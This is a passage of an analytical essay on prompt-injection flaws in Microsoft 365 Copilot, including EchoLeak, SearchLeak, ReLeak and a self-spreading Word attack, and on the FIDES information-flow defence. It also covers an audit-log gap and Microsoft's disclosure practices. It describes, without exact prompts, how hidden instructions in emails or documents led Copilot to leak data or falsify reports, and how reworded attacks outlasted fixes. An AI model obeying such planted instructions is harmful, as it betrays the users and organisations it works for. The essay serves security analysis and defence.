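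Suppose the injection works and the model issues a request to send the private message. A separate program makes the final decision, checking the label against a rule before any email leaves. If the rule forbids untrusted content from triggering an email to an external address, for example, the program blocks the request.

Applying this simply would make agents much less useful. One outside email would make everything after it untrusted, and a rule covering all outgoing mail would also block the summary for the manager. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text away from the main model where it can. It stores the text in a named variable, which the main model can pass along without reading the contents. If the task requires reading the text, a second model reads it in isolation. That model has no tools, and the system can restrict its answer to a fixed form. The user's request alone can then determine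 whether the agent sends a summary and to whom.

Confidentiality labels work in a similar way. In an example from *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email about sales figures that only Alex and Priya may see, and another that Alex shares with Marco. A reply based on both may go only to people allowed to read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send that reply to Marco without asking. This would prevent a leak even if there were no attacker and the model had made a mistake.

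Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of tasks and attacks for evaluating agents. With suitable rules in place, FIDES stopped every injection. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both had to obey the rules and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks turned off, FIDES's extra components reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% compared with the basic agent, and attacks succeeded again. These models are old, so the task-completion figures may be different with newer ones. The protection depends much less on the model than task completion does, but it requires correct labels and well-chosen rules.

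Microsoft has begun to release this work to developers. In May 2026 it added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists several limitations, including that each check adds some processing and that data from a tool the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, also has experimental support. In July, Mhungu (2026), in the newsletter *Data Security & AI Report*, still listed information-flow control as neither a product nor a preview.

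Nothing Microsoft has published about these releases indicates that Microsoft 365 Copilot uses information-flow control. Even if it did, the rules described so far would do little about the bank-details attack, which requires only that Copilot give a wrong answer. Microsoft itself says developers can do without FIDES when the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". The labels could still help if Copilot showed the employee that the account number came from an untrusted outside email.

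## Where the two cases part, tested against events since the talk

Bargury and Microsoft both expect some prompt injections to succeed. They disagree about how unusual these attacks are, how far customers can rely on fixes, and how much Microsoft should tell them. Researchers have reported several more flaws in Copilot since August 2024, and these reports allow a partial test of both positions.

### Is this ordinary post-compromise abuse?

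Misner's comparison with ordinary intrusions fits the three of Zenity's six demonstrations that start from a compromised account. A later test supports Misner on those three. IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* reports that in 2026 a team of authorised attackers at Barracuda, an email security company, showed what an intruder could do with one compromised account and Copilot.

The testers used Copilot to learn how the organisation worked and to draft a convincing message to the chief executive. After a separate attack gave them the chief executive's account too, Copilot helped them find a pending payment of $247,500 and write to finance staff, asking them to send the money to a different bank account. IDM doesn't report that any was transferred.

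Daniel Avulov, a researcher at Barracuda, reached a calm conclusion close to Misner's, even though his company has a commercial interest in alarm about email. He said that attack patterns remain the same and that defenders should use the monitoring data they already have to catch intruders quickly. Barracuda sees speed as the greatest new risk, which agrees with what Bargury said about LOLCopilot. If an intruder finds the right payment in minutes instead of days, the company has much less time to notice the break-in before the money is gone.

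Misner's comparison does not fit EchoLeak, which researchers at the start-up Aim Security found in January 2025. The attacker needed no account in the victim's organisation and only had to send an email. The attack was also zero-click, meaning the victim did not have to open the email or click a link, but the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, wrote that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and any emails, files and chats Copilot had fetched for it. Zenity's leak of August 2024 had revealed only a single yes or no, and only if the user clicked. EchoLeak needed no click and could extract text that the attacker had only guessed existed. It was still limited to what Copilot had loaded, so a single answer would not have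 leaked a whole mailbox.

Microsoft accepted EchoLeak as a vulnerability and assigned it CVE-2025-32711, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Events have therefore favoured Bargury on attacks from outside. Bargury had a one-bit demonstration to support the claim that an outsider could make Copilot find and extract sensitive data, and within six months another team had shown it on a serious scale.

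The repair took about five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and that further problems were found in May. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish before publishing on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, called five months very long for a flaw of this kind, but said part of the delay arose because the flaw was new and Aim had to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

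Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customer and that customers did not need to do anything. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or change in employees' behaviour would have prevented the attack. Aim was selling protection against this type of attack, so it had a reason to stress that point, but Microsoft does not appear to have disputed it.

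### Do the repairs hold?

Three reports from 2026 test Microsoft's layered defences and its repairs.

The first came from Varonis, a data-security company, which on 15 June published an account of a flaw it called SearchLeak. Once the victim clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address, the attacker could obtain emails, calendar entries and files that Copilot had indexed. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that the emails could include login codes and password-reset links that were still valid. Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published. The company said it had no evidence of malicious use.

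Reports differ on SearchLeak's severity under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual measure, which runs from 0 to 10 and depends partly on whether the victim has to do anything. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reported that Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 (medium), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high) because the database treated the attack as needing no user action. The Next Web checked both records and found 6.5 in each. The database may have changed its entry between the two reports.

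*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), Varonis's own account, calls the flaw critical, and according to The Next Web, Microsoft also rated it critical on its own scale. Microsoft's published classification for AI flaws is more lenient, putting a theft that needs a click one level lower, at "important". The harsher rating seems right, because one click is weak protection when the link leads to a real Microsoft site. Staff training and link filters both encourage people to trust such addresses.

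The second report concerns documents, and its outcome was worse for Microsoft. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, told Microsoft on 6 March 2026 that a document containing hidden instructions could make Copilot in Word falsify the report it was helping to write. Copilot could also copy the instructions into the new report, so a colleague who later used that report as a source would spread them further. The victim had to give Copilot the document as source material, though *Copilot w Wordzie miał pomagać w tworzeniu dokumentów. Mógł rozsiewać wirusy* (Lis, 2026) adds that in one mode Copilot could find the file by itself.

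As in the bank-details case, the reported harm was false content, not a leak. In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. Copilot then changes the company's own figures in the financial report the employee is preparing.

En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), on Måløy's blog, gives the history of the repairs. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and put a first mitigation in place on 3 April. On 9 April Måløy found that it stopped the original attack, but got a reworded version to work the same day. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5, as a second mitigation. A day later Måløy reproduced the whole attack on the even newer GPT-5.6. Måløy published on 28 July, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* that the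 attack still worked.

This is the best public evidence so far for Bargury's estimate that an attacker could replace a blocked wording within hours. It is only one case, and Måløy knew the system well after working on it with Microsoft for a month. The case also gives reason to doubt that better models alone will solve the problem, but it doesn't support Bargury's stronger claim that more advanced models are easier to break.

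It is unclear whether the flaw still exists. Amir (2026), in *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, reported that Microsoft said it had addressed the findings. That conflicts with Måløy's account unless Microsoft meant only the particular attacks Måløy had sent in. Lis's account of 18 August fits that narrower reading, saying that Microsoft had blocked specific versions of the attack but modified ones could still succeed. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy appears to have announced a full fix since then, so companies would be wise to assume that a new version of the attack could work.

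On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak published three more zero-click leaks under the name ReLeak. The team is now part of Cato Networks, a network-security company that bought Aim in September 2025 and published its own account of the leaks in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question while the attacker's email sat unread in the mailbox, and confidential data from the victim's email could then reach the attacker (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026).

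Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft repaired the most serious one on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). The most serious flaw therefore took between four and just over seven weeks to repair, and the others took between 12 and 16. All three repairs were faster than EchoLeak's, possibly because Microsoft's teams already understood the problem. Cato knew of no customers who had been attacked.

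ReLeak also bears on Microsoft's preference for deterministic defences. Microsoft's probabilistic injection filters stopped none of the three attacks. Pixel Magazine reports that one attack sent data out through Copilot's code-running component, which Microsoft's documentation said could not send anything to the internet. A deterministic rule guarantees safety only if the software enforces it correctly, and here it did not.

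Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so a fix reaches every customer at once and nobody has to install it. With ordinary software, attackers often exploit the weeks or months before some companies update. Customers did not have to do anything to get the fixes for EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak, and nobody has reported real-world abuse of any of them.

The record also suggests that Microsoft can repair data-theft flaws more reliably than the Word flaw. To steal data, an attacker needs a way to get it out of Copilot, and Microsoft can definitively close each way out once someone reports it, though new ones appear as Copilot gains abilities such as writing files and running code. The Word flaw has no way out to close, because the damage is in the document that the user asked Copilot to write. To block that attack, Microsoft has to get the model to ignore the attacker's instructions, and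 its defences for that are only probabilistic.

### Why counting flaws cannot settle the matter

Reports of flaws like these can't establish that Copilot is getting less secure, or even that it is no better. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", in the words Faisal quotes. They may be right, but the reports can't establish that either.

Each report shows that an attack worked at least once, in conditions the researchers chose. None gives the number of failed attempts, and researchers seldom publish when all their attacks on a product fail. The number of victims depends on both the success rate and how often attackers try, and public sources give neither figure. Copilot had 30 million paid seats by July 2026, according to Constantin, so even a tiny success rate could produce many victims if attackers tried often.

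The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look. Suppose Copilot had 20 serious flaws one year and researchers found two. If Microsoft then cut the number to ten, but better tools let researchers find half of those, the reported total would rise from two to five even though the product had become safer. This is a practical concern because Cato used AI agents to search systematically for weaknesses and to refine the attacks in ReLeak, as Pixel Magazine notes.

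Aim, Cato, Varonis and Zenity all sell security products, so finding a striking flaw in a famous assistant is good publicity for them. Their findings are still sound, because Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaws. But the commercial interest affects which products their researchers examine and which results they promote. It probably draws them to Copilot more than to a lesser-known assistant that might be less secure.

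Press counts of disclosures can also mislead. The Next Web counted three in six months and said each got past protections that the previous fix should have provided. But Aim had published one of them, EchoLeak, a year before SearchLeak, and another, Reprompt, affected the consumer version of Copilot, for which Microsoft has different safeguards.

The absence of known abuse deserves similar caution. It is reasonable evidence that criminals were not exploiting these flaws on a large scale, but an attack with no intruder and no click leaves the victim little to notice. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers carries more weight than a researcher's would, because Microsoft can search its own records, though it has not explained publicly how it checked. The assurance about ReLeak comes from Cato, which can't see inside the systems of Microsoft's customers.

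There is some evidence that people outside research teams use prompt injection. Microsoft found numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants' memory, for example to make an assistant later favour a particular supplier. This evidence concerns AI assistants generally and shows only that people tried, so the success rate remains uncertain.

### What Microsoft owes its customers

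The dispute over disclosure began with a fault that, for a time, let Copilot read some files for a user without the organisation's audit log recording which ones. Companies use these logs to investigate break-ins, find out what a departing employee took, and show regulators who has seen personal data.

Zack Korman of Pistachio, which sells security training, noticed the fault on 4 July 2025 and reported it to Microsoft immediately. Korman found it by chance while testing a product that relied on the log. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman argued that the same gaps must therefore have arisen by accident in many organisations.

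Copilot's behaviour began to change within a week, while Microsoft's tracking page still listed the report as one its staff were trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft said a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that Korman could publish the next day. An outside test a few days later, described in Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, confirmed the repair. The log listed the files for a similar request, as it should.

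Microsoft decided not to issue a CVE and, in a call on 14 August, told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. It first said that it issues CVEs for fixes "when customers need to take action to stay protected", whereas this one would reach Copilot automatically. Korman replied that this was not Microsoft's published policy. Microsoft then gave a different reason, that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical".

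The first explanation does not match Microsoft's practice. Two months earlier, Microsoft had publicised a CVE for EchoLeak, which also needed no action by customers, and it did the same for SearchLeak in 2026. The second explanation is consistent with the policy, as Korman accepts. Some threshold is sensible, because a company that constantly changes its servers would overwhelm its customers with notices if it announced every repair.

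Korman objects to Microsoft's policy of using severity ratings to decide which flaws get a CVE. As Korman describes the rules for issuing CVEs, a flaw should get one when someone other than Microsoft needs to assess the risk, and Korman thinks Microsoft should judge that from the particular flaw. For instance, a hospital that relies on the log to meet American health-privacy rules would need to know that its records might be incomplete.

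Korman has the better argument. Microsoft's repair stopped new gaps in the log, but nothing suggests that it filled the old ones. Customers therefore needed to stop treating their earlier records as complete, which they couldn't do without being told. By contrast, when Microsoft repairs a leak that nobody has exploited, customers have little left to do. The gaps in the log also weaken Misner's reply to the talk. Misner recommended monitoring as a defence against intruders who use Copilot, and monitoring depends on records of what Copilot opened.

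Korman later added an update saying that Bargury had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier and that Microsoft had not fixed it. One of the 2024 demonstrations did involve reading sensitive content without leaving the usual trace. Bargury said at the time that Zenity was working with Microsoft on everything in the talk, so Microsoft probably knew of the problem well before Korman's report. Neither company has publicly explained why the problem lasted until August 2025.

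Måløy faced the opposite choice with the Word flaw: whether to warn people about something Microsoft had not fully repaired. Publishing can help attackers, and Måløy had already postponed it, once at Microsoft's request. Måløy eventually published a warning because companies cannot reduce a risk they have never heard of, but left out the wording of the attack. The warning advised users to treat outside documents as untrusted when using them with Copilot, look through them first, and check what Copilot writes before passing it on. Microsoft's silence about the audit log left customers without even this modest guidance. An organisation investigating events before 18 August 2025 still can't treat a missing log entry as proof that nobody read a file through Copilot.
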